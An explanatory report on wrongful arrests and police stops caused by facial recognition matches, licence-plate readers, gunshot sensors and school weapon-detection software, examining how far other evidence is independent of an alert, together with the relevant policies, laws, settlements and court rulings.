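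The lead investigator phoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The investigator applied for a warrant in July, citing the match and the manager's choice, and a judge signed it. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, about two months after the arrest.

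Accounts differ on how many witnesses identified Dillon. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reported that two had picked him, and that police were citing this to show they had not relied on the software alone. The later complaint, which quotes the case records, describes only one identification, by the manager, who was working that night but did not hear everything the man said to the girl. Dillon alleges that police never showed the girl any photographs. One witness therefore seems more likely. A second witness viewing the same six photographs would have added little, since both would have seen the same lookalike.

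Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man as a Child Abductor* (2026) called the software's match the only evidence linking Dillon to the crime. Police answered that they also had a lineup. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they differ on whether the lineup counts as separate evidence. Dillon's lawyers argue that the manager's choice "merely repeated" the match. That is slightly too strong, because she could have rejected all six photographs. Her choice therefore added a little evidence, but not enough to turn a weak lead into a strong case.

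The department's rule required officers to base any action on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the software's results. It did not specify what such a determination required, and as the ACLU of Florida points out, an officer could reasonably have thought that a lineup was enough. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

The manager had also given police evidence that did not depend on the software. On 9 November, five weeks before anyone reported a match, she told the investigator that the man was a regular customer she had seen several times. Her familiarity with him is a reason to trust her later identification more than a stranger's, but his regular visits are also a reason to doubt that he was Dillon, who would have had to travel more than 300 miles for each one. Dillon alleges that the warrant application included her identification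 but left out both the distance and her remark about regular visits.

He alleges that it also left out a second check. The investigator had asked for records from licence plate readers, and they showed neither of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county from 1 to 3 November. This check could have supported the match, but it counted weakly against it, since Dillon could have travelled in another vehicle or along roads without a reader.

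### Kimberlee Williams: officers compare the photographs themselves

Police had even less evidence against Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she says she had never visited. The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’* traces how the accusation spread.

In December 2019 a woman withdrew about $17,000 from a SunTrust branch in Maryland using forged cheques. The bank's investigator posted surveillance photographs on CrimeDex, an online service where police and corporate investigators share bulletins about suspects. An unidentified person replied that facial recognition software suggested Williams. The investigator compared her arrest photographs with the bank's pictures, agreed, and told police in Montgomery County in March 2020. About a week later he told police in two other counties, without mentioning the software,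 that the woman in their cases "was recognized" as Williams.

Officers in all three counties compared the photographs and charged her. Four organisations had now identified the same woman, but all of the identifications started from one search. Each later one was only another judgement that the faces looked alike, like the detective's reported comparison of photographs in the Lipps case. Straight Arrow News' *Facial-recognition software sent her to jail for months* quotes letters to the three departments in which the ACLU called this kind of verification "worthless".

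An officer's own comparison is weaker than a lineup because the officer already knows whom the investigation has singled out and because the comparison includes no fillers. In a lineup, a witness who is guessing will often pick a filler, which reveals the guess. An officer who looks at one suspect and says "yes, that's her" could also be guessing, but nothing in the procedure would expose it.

One Montgomery County detective seems to have noticed the gap. In an April 2020 email quoted in a letter from the ACLU (2026), he wrote that he was unsure how the bank's investigators had identified Williams, and mentioned the need for "a separate verification". According to The Spokesman-Review, no officer in the three counties reported checking where Williams was at the time of the crimes or whether she had any connection to Maryland. Yu and Wessler say that she had social media posts tagged with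 locations in Oklahoma.

Besides the visual comparison, police in Montgomery and Anne Arundel counties cited her convictions for cheque fraud, which were real and much older than the search. But the bank's investigator had worked from arrest photographs. If the search also ran on a database of them, everyone it could have returned had been arrested, so a candidate's criminal record was much less surprising than it looked. Her record for this type of fraud was still some evidence, but it had no bearing on whether she had been in Maryland.

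Anne Arundel County police would not discuss the case but told reporters that the department "independently investigates and corroborates" outside tips. An officer who separately compares the same two photographs is independent of the bank in the sense of not working for it, but is still likely to be wrong in the same cases as the software.

### A test for independence

A detective cannot calculate how often a particular witness and a particular algorithm make the same mistake. Asking whether the evidence would exist, and could have supported a different conclusion, if the system had never raised the alert serves much the same purpose.

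Evidence can be independent of an alert even if the alert prompted someone to look for it. Detectives had no reason to examine Angela Lipps's bank records until she became a suspect, but her bank would have recorded the same purchases in Tennessee even if West Fargo had never run a search. The table applies the question to the evidence in the Dillon and Williams cases.

| Evidence | Would it exist without the alert? | Could it have pointed elsewhere? |
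|---|---|---|
| The manager's choice of Dillon from the lineup | No, police built the lineup around the match | Only by failing to pick him, since the other five were not suspects |
| Officers' comparison of Williams with the bank's pictures | No | Only by rejecting her, and the officers knew that others had already identified her |
| The manager's remark that the man was a regular customer | Yes, she made it five weeks earlier | Yes, it suggested somebody local |
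| Licence plate records | Yes, the readers record passing vehicles anyway | Yes, they showed no trace of Dillon's |
| The restaurant's online order records, which Dillon alleges police never requested | Yes, if the man ordered online | Yes, to whoever held the account |
| Williams's social media posts | Yes | Yes, they placed her in Oklahoma |

Evidence can pass this test and still share an error with the alert. If a thief uses one stolen identity at two banks, each bank will hold a genuine record naming the victim, and neither record depends on the other. A detective therefore also has to ask whether a single mistake or deception could have produced both signals. This happened in June 1980, when one faulty piece of equipment produced the false missile warnings at two American command posts. Evidence can also pass the test and be weak. If half the people in a town own a black jacket, finding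 one in a suspect's wardrobe proves very little, even if it is independent of the software.

Police can get more independent evidence from the same witness by asking for it earlier. If they write down her description of the offender before they run a search, she may mention a scar, a height or an accent that rules out the person the software returns. If they ask only after she has seen the suspect's photograph, she may base her description partly on the photograph.

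## What must police have besides a face match before an arrest?

Police in the United States need *probable cause* to arrest someone. This is the level of evidence the Constitution requires for an arrest or a warrant. It is more than mere suspicion but much less than a jury needs to convict, and judges do not express it as a percentage. Police departments, state legislatures and courts differ on how far a face match counts towards it. The weakest rules only bar police from relying on a match alone. The strictest also forbid them to add to the match in the usual way, by showing a witness a lineup.

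### Policies that treat a match as a lead

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department has one of the most minimal rules. Its *Use of Facial Recognition* classes possible matches as "investigative leads only" and bars officers from using them as "the sole basis for an arrest or identification". The ban covers witnesses and victims as well as suspects. Because the rule only prohibits relying on a match alone, any further evidence satisfies it.

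According to the New York Police Department's *Facial Recognition*, a page of questions and answers, a match does not establish probable cause, and the detective must show "with other corroborating evidence" that the person committed the crime. Several people must also analyse the software's suggestion before a detective receives it. In 2019 the unit that runs the searches received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches. Because a search that ranks faces by similarity usually returns a candidate, this suggests that the analysts often rejected what the software offered. The department does not say on the page how many of the 2,510 were correct.

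New York's rule doesn't define corroboration, so a detective could count a witness's choice from a lineup built around the match as corroboration. The police department's statement that it has never arrested anyone "solely" because of a face search is therefore not very reassuring, since it would be true even if detectives had added a misleading lineup to every false match.

The department also says it knows of no false arrest in the city that resulted from a match. That claim now looks out of date. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a law review article, cites an August 2025 *New York Times* report about Trevis Williams. New York police arrested him on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman, although he was eight inches taller than the offender and had been 12 miles away at the time.

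In a letter about the Maryland State Police's policy, the ACLU of Maryland argued that warnings against relying solely on a match do not prevent wrongful arrests unless police explain them further. In most of the known cases, it wrote, police had received such a warning and arrested an innocent person anyway. These cases do not show how often the warning works, because when an officer heeds it and drops a lead, there is no wrongful arrest to count.

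### Laws in Maryland and Indiana

Since October 2024, Maryland law has allowed a face match to help establish probable cause only if other evidence, obtained independently by police, supports it. The law binds every police force in the state, and a police chief cannot amend it. But it leaves room for argument about what "independently" means. A detective might say that a witness's lineup identification counts because the witness never saw the software's results, while a defence lawyer would reply that the software picked the suspect shown in the lineup.

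The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police who have used the software to identify a suspect from holding a lineup "unless there is other evidence" to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The rule took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

This rule applies earlier than most, because detectives must find other evidence before a witness sees the suspect's photograph. But it regulates lineups and does not mention arrests, so it does not stop an officer from skipping the lineup and applying for a warrant based on the match and his own comparison of two photographs. It also does not specify how strong the other evidence must be.

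New Jersey lawmakers were also considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants as of 11 November 2026, when ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* reported that a committee had advanced it.

Jones would regulate an even earlier step by requiring police to get a warrant before they run a face search. That would reduce the number of searches and limit them to cases a judge thought justified. It would not make a given match more likely to be correct, so police would still need a rule about what to do with the result.

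### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Detroit's police must follow stricter rules than any of these because of a shoplifting case. In 2018 a man stole from a shop in the city, and police ran a blurry image of him through facial recognition software, which led them to Robert Williams. A security contractor then picked Williams from a set of photographs, but she had seen the theft only on the shop's video, the same recording that the blurry image came from.

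Officers arrested Williams at his home in January 2020, in front of his family. Jones recounts that when Williams held the surveillance pictures up to his face, an officer said, "The computer must have gotten it wrong." According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, police held him for thirty hours.

Williams sued in April 2021. A federal court dismissed the case on 28 June 2024, after he and the city reached a settlement that the court can enforce for four years. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* puts the city's payment at $300,000. The table lists the main terms from the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)*, each with the failure it addresses. The ACLU represented Williams, so it had an interest in the terms looking strong.

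| What Detroit's police must do | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Find independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before holding a lineup | A witness picks an innocent person because he resembles the offender |
| Never seek an arrest warrant on a match and a lineup identification alone | Detectives treat the witness's pick as confirmation and stop investigating |
| Document the independent steps that established probable cause, and have two supervisors sign | Detectives take few steps, and nobody senior notices |
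| Record the quality of the probe image and how many other photographs of the suspect the search failed to return | Detectives trust a match without knowing how weak it is |
| Give those records to the prosecutor if the case leads to charges against anyone | Prosecutors and defendants never learn how police found the suspect |
| Use a different photograph in the lineup, and do not tell the witness about the match | The witness sees the very picture the software chose, or defers to the computer |
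| Show the photographs one at a time and record the witness's confidence | The witness compares the faces with one another and picks the closest |

The requirement to count missing photographs uses information that police already have. If the database holds five pictures of a man and the search returns only one, the software scored the other four as less similar to the offender. He may have been older or facing away in those four, or the single match may have been a fluke of lighting or angle.

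The settlement also required Detroit to review every case since February 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, with or without a lineup, police had to tell the prosecutor. Without this review, the new rules would not have helped people whom police had already arrested.

The settlement is more or less strict depending on how one reads its central term. In the ACLU's summary, the detective's independent steps must establish probable cause without the match or the lineup. Taken literally, this means that the other evidence must be enough for an arrest by itself, and detectives can use the match only as a lead. A less strict police policy is quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a ruling in a later Detroit case. The policy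 bars a warrant request based on a match and a lineup unless there is "additional independent reliable evidence". Under that wording, a detective could combine all three to establish probable cause.

Either version will sometimes let a guilty person go. Suppose a robber leaves no fingerprints or phone records, a face search produces a name, and the victim picks that person from a lineup. Detroit's police are not allowed to seek a warrant on that evidence, though they might well have been able to if an informant had given them the same name. The difference in treatment is reasonable, because a face search, unlike an informant, picks people for their resemblance to the offender. Still, nobody knows how often the software and the victim are both right and the rule lets the offender go.

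Detroit had other reasons to accept strict terms. Its police had arrested Michael Oliver after a false match, although he had tattoos on his arms and the offender had none. He received $110,000 in August 2024 (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). James Craig, then the city's police chief, said in 2020 that if his officers used facial recognition alone, they would misidentify people 96% of the time. This was a rough estimate of what would happen if police did nothing else, though Jones treats it as the system's error rate.

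### How a court tests a warrant

Elsewhere, and often in these places too, a wrongly arrested person has to rely on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The claim is hard to win if police had a warrant, because a valid warrant is normally a complete defence for the officer, even when the person was innocent.

The exception depends on the affidavit, the sworn statement of evidence that the officer gave the judge to get the warrant. The person suing must show that the officer included false statements or left out facts, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the false statements, adds the missing facts and considers whether the corrected affidavit would still establish probable cause. If it would, the claim fails.

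The officer may also have *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless the right they violated was clearly established at the time. Usually the person suing has to point to an earlier case with similar facts, and the first person to sue over harm from a new technology has none to cite.

### Osorio v. Kilmer: a match and nothing else

On 30 August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his driving licence was fake and turned him away. Security cameras had a clear view of his face.

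Diario Judicial, an Argentine legal news site, describes what followed, based on the ruling by Judge S. Chad Meredith. A local detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the video through facial recognition software. It returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile under a different name, which Kilmer took to be Osorio's. In the sworn complaint that led to the warrant, Kilmer wrote that he had found the police photograph using investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that they showed the same man, but he did not mention facial recognition. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the man at the bank were both black men with facial hair but had different features, haircuts and head shapes.

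Diario Judicial dates Osorio's arrest in Florida to 9 January 2025, while ID Tech, relying on Reuters, puts it in 2024. The January date is more likely because Diario Judicial gives a full sequence of events, including his release on bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he showed he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked for judgment before either side had gathered evidence. On 6 November 2026 Meredith refused. He held that the Constitution does not allow an arrest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody committed a crime. Apart from the match and the photo comparison, Kilmer's complaint described only the crime, not the person who committed it. Meredith saw "good reason" to think the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified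 Osorio.

Kilmer cited an earlier case in which a court had excused an officer for failing to check information. Meredith answered that the officer in that case had not misled anyone, and that the information had come from an FBI file. In his view, failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from failing to check an AI's conclusion. This judgement depends on how reliable the two sources are, so it could change if the software became as dependable in real investigations as official records.

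Kilmer claimed immunity, arguing that no court had previously ruled out relying on facial recognition alone. Meredith found that the general principles were already clear, because earlier cases forbade officers to rely on unreliable evidence or obtain warrants with recklessly false statements. He added that the case was so obvious that it needed no precedent. He imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then applies for a warrant citing "investigative tools". He conceded that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. The toy's answers have no connection with guilt, so the comparison understates how much a match can reveal. But it captures the fault in the warrant application, which gave the judge no way to tell a good method from a worthless one.

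At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio claims.

### Woodruff v. Oliver: a match and a witness

In January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that a woman he had spent several hours with had helped an armed man steal his car. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, sent images of her from the station's cameras for a face search. The images were not high-definition, and a hat hid her forehead and eyebrows.

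Several people reviewed the identification of Porcha Woodruff, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The face search produced 73 candidates. An analyst narrowed them to Woodruff, a colleague reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. The evidence doesn't show how the analyst chose her. The victim then picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup. A police captain and a prosecutor approved the warrant request, and a magistrate signed the warrant.

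Police had already taken some of the precautions that Detroit later adopted. The lineup used a different photograph from the one the software had returned, and another detective had chosen the pictures. Those steps did not prevent the mistake because the new photograph showed the same lookalike. The new photograph was also eight years old.

Police also had a lead that did not come from the software. They had caught a man driving the stolen car and shown him an image of the woman. He called her Trinidad, the same name the victim had given, and said she was his Facebook friend. The ruling does not mention any attempt to find her Facebook account.

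When officers brought Woodruff in on 16 February, Oliver saw at once that she was the wrong person. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, which did not fit the woman in the video, and had a large rose tattoo on her right arm. By Oliver's account, Oliver told a supervisor, tried to reach the prosecutor and informed the magistrate, but could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff left custody that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges against her remained until 7 March. Detroit's procedure required several people to approve the arrest, but the officer who discovered the mistake could not end the case.

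Woodruff sued Oliver, and in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver. Woodruff's lawyer had argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have revealed the pregnancy. Levy answered that a court judges a warrant by what is in the affidavit, and that the lawyer had cited no law requiring an officer who knows of no evidence that the suspect is innocent to keep investigating.

He also listed facts that the affidavit had left out, including the tattoo. Oliver had read in a criminal record that Woodruff had a tattoo on one arm, but had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy held that the omission may have been negligent but was not reckless, and that including the fact would not have changed the result, because the tattoo might have been small, faded or out of view. This is generous to the officer, because the magistrate might have wanted to consider the discrepancy before signing,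 even if it had an innocent explanation.

The face search was not among the omissions he listed. The ACLU argued separately that the search had tainted the lineup and so left police without probable cause, but Woodruff's side told the judge it was not adopting that argument. Levy described the argument at length and indicated that parts of it were compelling. She declined to decide it because courts normally rule only on what the parties argue, so the case does not establish that a match and a lineup amount to probable cause. In a footnote, Levy added that Oliver would probably have had immunity even if the ACLU was right, since nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

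### State v. Tolbert: a match the judge never heard about

Nobody has shown that the software was wrong in the case of Qeyeon Tolbert. On 14 February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland recorded one man shooting another from behind. The gunman ran off, returned a few minutes later in different trousers, then went towards a building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with similar clothes, build, hair and gait walk from the area of that building to a shop.

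Police sent images from the shop's cameras to a regional police intelligence centre, which ran a search on Clearview AI. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Tolbert. The detective's affidavit for a search warrant states that police had "received an identification" from the centre and had learned the man was on parole at an apartment in the building. It does not mention facial recognition. Officers searched the apartment and found a pistol and a black Adidas outfit like the gunman's, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder.

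In January 2025 the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, ruled that prosecutors could not use anything from the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for a warrant by itself. According to The Record, prosecutors said his ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge". A court that enforces honesty in warrant applications may therefore have to let a murder case collapse.

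An appeal court reversed the ruling that September, but it did not find that the search was lawful. Writing for the court in *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) explained that McMonagle had not determined whether the detective misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough. McMonagle also had to consider a separate Ohio rule about hidden inferences, which allows an officer to draw conclusions in an affidavit but requires that the judge have a chance to test the significant ones. A conclusion is more significant the more directly it bears on the decision and the longer the chain of reasoning behind it. For example, "Police received an identification" leaves out a search of billions of images, a list of several people and somebody's choice among them.

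The trial court excluded the evidence again, and the state appealed again. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and its allies filed that April during the second appeal, describes what the detective knew and left out. The centre's email had called Tolbert only a "likely match". A notice on the results warned investigators to treat them as leads and verify them independently. The search had also returned photographs of other people.

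Without the identification, much of the evidence remains. Cameras had led detectives to the building before anyone used facial recognition, and the detectives later watched the man from the shop go in and out of its front entrance. But Tolbert argues that the video never shows the gunman entering that building on the night of the murder, and that it shows him at another one nearby. The weakest part of the case was the belief that the man in the shop was the gunman, which came from detectives comparing two videos. The software only put a name to the man in the shop, so even a perfect match would have left that belief in doubt.

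### Candour and corroboration

In each of these cases, a court asked what the judge who issued the warrant knew, and only indirectly whether police had investigated well enough. Kilmer's complaint had no other evidence once Meredith set the match aside. Woodruff's case had a witness, and her side did not adopt the argument that the face search had tainted the witness's choice. Tolbert's case falls between these two, because the match was concealed but there was other evidence, which may or may not be enough.

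Meredith and Levy reached different conclusions about immunity, but on different facts. An officer might reasonably believe that a witness's choice was enough to identify the suspect, while Kilmer, on the facts alleged, had only the software's match and his own visual comparison. Levy noted that judges in her federal circuit can consider rulings by other courts there when deciding whether a right is clearly established. Kentucky and Michigan are both in that circuit, so the next person arrested on a face match alone in either state may be able to cite Osorio's case.

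Under the rulings, a "lead only" policy can also help show that an officer had been warned against relying on a match alone. Breaking a department's rule does not in itself violate the Constitution. But Florence's policy stated that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Meredith treated this as a warning that Kilmer had ignored. This could give departments a perverse reason to have no policy. Fargo had none when police arrested Angela Lipps, so an officer there can more easily say that nobody had warned him. Warnings printed on the search results, like those in Tolbert's case, weaken that excuse.

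A detective could be completely honest with the judge about a search and a lineup and still get a warrant for an innocent person, if the judge believes the witness has confirmed the match. The Detroit terms are stricter than the constitutional test because they do not depend on the judge spotting the problem. They also require police to pass on the records of the search. Without those records, a defendant may never know there is anything to challenge.

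### Immigration officers and Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers may be relying on a face match alone. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and compares it with government records, to establish identity and immigration status in the street. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that year that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated the person was a foreigner.

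Thompson opposes the practice, and his statement reports second-hand what officials told Congress. It gives good reason to think the agency has claimed the right to treat a match as conclusive, but it does not show how often officers do so.

When a face match conflicts with a birth certificate, officers have reason to check further. The certificate has no photograph, so it cannot show that the person holding it is the person it names. This is some reason to trust the face over the document, but the match may also be wrong. A borrowed certificate and a false match are unrelated mistakes, so a disagreement between the two sources is informative. If officers also scan people whom they have little prior reason to suspect, false matches will make up a larger share of all matches, because fewer of those scanned will be people police are looking for.

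A wrong match is harder to catch in immigration enforcement than in an ordinary police case. Immigration officers can make some arrests without a warrant, and their agency's own officials sign most of the warrants they use, so there may be no judge to tell about the software. The statute under which Osorio sued covers only people acting under state authority, and the Supreme Court allows very few similar claims against federal officers.

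## How are urgent police alerts checked before officers act?

An officer who hears that a stolen car has just passed a camera, or that microphones have picked up gunfire, has minutes at most to check the alert and no judge to consult. A detective with a face match can usually spend days looking for other evidence before asking a judge for a warrant. To stop somebody briefly, police in the United States need only *reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard than probable cause that requires specific facts suggesting the person is involved in a crime.

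Requiring long inquiries would make urgent alerts useless, because the car would be gone or the victim dead before the inquiry finished. Organisations can instead use a check that fits the time available. They can also take mild action at once and leave harsher steps until somebody has confirmed the alert.

### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, turns each plate into text and checks it against a list of vehicles police want to find. An alert may be wrong because the camera misread the plate. Even a correctly read plate can trigger a wrong alert if the list entry belongs to another vehicle or nobody removed it after the owner got the car back. Police forces therefore commonly tell officers to compare the plate with the alert by eye and to confirm the record with a dispatcher or a database.

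One night in March 2009, a license plate reader in San Francisco got one digit of Denise Green's plate wrong. The officers in the camera car did not confirm the number by eye, but they asked a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. The dispatcher had checked the misread number against the database, so the check did not catch the camera's mistake. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco* points out that the stolen vehicle was a grey truck and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

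Sergeant Ja Han Kim then stopped her, also without confirming the plate. As many as six officers took part in the stop, according to Willamette Law Online's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014). They held her at gunpoint, forced her to her knees and kept her in handcuffs for nearly 20 minutes.

A trial judge dismissed Green's lawsuit, calling the stop a "good faith, reasonable mistake", but a federal appeal court reinstated the case in May 2014. The opinion in *Denise Green v. City & County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014) left it to a jury to decide whether the officers had acted reasonably. EFF, a digital rights group, took the ruling to mean that an unverified alert "is not enough to pull someone over", which goes a little further than the court did. The judges also refused to decide the disputed claims in Green's favour without a trial (Justia, *Green v. City & Ctny. of San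 Francisco*, 2014).

San Francisco trained its officers to make both checks, but the ACLU of Northern California says the city had no formal policy requiring the camera's operator to verify a reading. Each of the two groups of officers involved could assume that the other had checked it.

In a similar stop in Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, the plate number did match the alert, so reading the plate by eye would not have prevented the stop. Brittney Gilliam was in a Dodge SUV with Colorado plates, along with her daughter, sister and two nieces. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with the same number on a Montana plate. According to PBS, officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes and handcuffed some of the children. Atlanta Black Star reports that Gilliam alleged in her lawsuit that she repeatedly offered to show her registration and no officer would look at it. Reason's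 *Brickbat* (2024) reports that the city paid $1.9 million to settle, and that prosecutors called the incident "unacceptable and preventable" but charged nobody.

Comparing the plate's state and the vehicle type with the record would have revealed the error in seconds. An officer who checks only the digits can follow the instruction to "confirm the plate" and still miss the error.

These stops have continued. In May 2024, police in North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, held 18-year-old La'Nisha Hemingway at gunpoint after a license plate reader wrongly identified her Dodge Charger as stolen. The city settled for $250,000, according to the Police Funding Database.

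Accuracy figures for plate readers are easy to misinterpret. ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* reports that Green's lawyer said the readers can be wrong as much as 8% of the time. If that means 8% of plates, the share of wrong alerts could be much higher or lower. Suppose a camera reads 100,000 plates and gets 8,000 wrong. A misreading raises an alert only when the wrong number is on the list. If that happens for three in every 1,000 misreadings, there are 24 false alerts. If 50 of the passing cars are stolen and the camera reads 46 of their plates correctly, 24 of the 70 alerts, or about a third, are false.

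Those numbers are invented, but the result is realistic. In a trial by police in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, more than a third of the alerts from fixed cameras were misreadings. Newer cameras may make fewer errors.

### Gunshot sensors

Many American cities have hired a company called ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking, to detect gunfire with microphones on roofs and poles. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone that picks up a bang half a second after another microphone is about 170 metres further from the source. Software can use several such differences to calculate where the bang happened, and it also estimates whether the sound was a gunshot. An employee of the company then listens to the recording and dismisses the alert or sends it to police, usually within a minute.

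The employee can recognise a lorry backfiring or a helicopter, but is judging the same recording as the software, so a firework that the software classifies as a gunshot may well sound like one to the employee too. An emergency call from a resident is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the alert, though the resident can mistake the same firework for a shot. Spent cartridge cases on the pavement are evidence that a firework would not leave, but officers can look for them only after they arrive.

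Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which had passed the company's review. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that police had confirmed a shooting after between 8% and 20% of alerts, depending on the month. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people accused of crimes and opposes the system, later analysed nearly nine years of New York's alerts and put the confirmed share at 16%.

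The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%. Its figure differs so much from the city auditors' figure mainly because they count alerts that lead to nothing in opposite ways. The company counts an alert as correct unless police report an error to it. The auditors counted an alert as confirmed only if officers found evidence, and a gunman who fires from a moving car or uses a revolver may leave none.

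Of 940 alerts in New York in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not settle the other 771. The share that were real shootings could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%. The lower figure matters more to an officer on the way to the scene, because it is the chance of finding something to act on.

Officers who treat a gunshot alert as proof of gunfire may see whatever they find as confirmation. In January 2024, Chicago officers responding to an alert heard a bang and shot at a boy who was setting off fireworks, but missed him. The city stopped using the alert system that September.

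Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether an alert alone justifies a stop, because police usually have other evidence. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeal court upheld the stop of a car in Peoria, Illinois. Residents had also phoned to report shots, and the car was leaving the area just afterwards. The judges doubted that a single alert would have been enough. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed the search of a man officers had found alone near the location of an alert about a minute after it was issued. When he saw them, he sped up and turned one side of his body away.

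Police found a gun in both cases, as is typical of cases that reach these courts. People whom officers stop, search and release have no conviction to appeal, so judges see few of the stops that turn up nothing. In Chicago, the inspector general linked at least 1,056 stops to alerts. Some officers had also cited the number of past alerts in an area as a reason to stop or pat down someone there. If most of those alerts led to no evidence, the count is a poor reason to suspect anyone. It also rises wherever the city installs microphones.

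Gunshot sensors may still help get officers to a scene. A study of Kansas City and Chicago led by the criminologist Eric Piza found that police with sensors collected more ballistic evidence, but it did not find that shootings fell.

### Weapon detection at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps outside his school after football practice. Software had flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Three officials had looked at the image and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first police officer arrived.

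The software, made by Omnilert, searches images from Baltimore County's school cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's staff review the flagged images and forward some to the school system. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the same messages, but only "for awareness purposes".

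| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the original alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | Officers are on their way, according to the students' lawsuit |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

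Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened. The Banner, a Baltimore news site, reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Enlarging it on a phone could hide the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed the message only after police had cleared the grounds. The lawyer for Allen and three friends says instead that she "overrides the cancellation", according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. The inspector general's version is more convincing because the principal had no evident reason to knowingly overrule three colleagues, but neither version has been tested in court.

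The check was quick and correct, but it controlled only one route to the police, and the principal used another. She contacted the school's police officer, who called the precinct because it was after hours. Neither step required anyone to ask whether the alert was still active. By the time officers set out, they were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like a witness's account, not an automated alert. The bank investigator similarly didn't mention software when telling police that Kimberlee Williams "was recognized".

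Ten people in the police department had received the Kenwood alert, and a sergeant had helped to cancel it. The officers who drew their guns apparently did not know it had been cancelled. The lawsuit also alleges that they had the picture of Allen and did not look at it first. Police told The Banner that they had acted "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be true of the individual officers, but the department had better information than it gave them.

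The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The school system said it had trained administrators before turning on the software, but investigators could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

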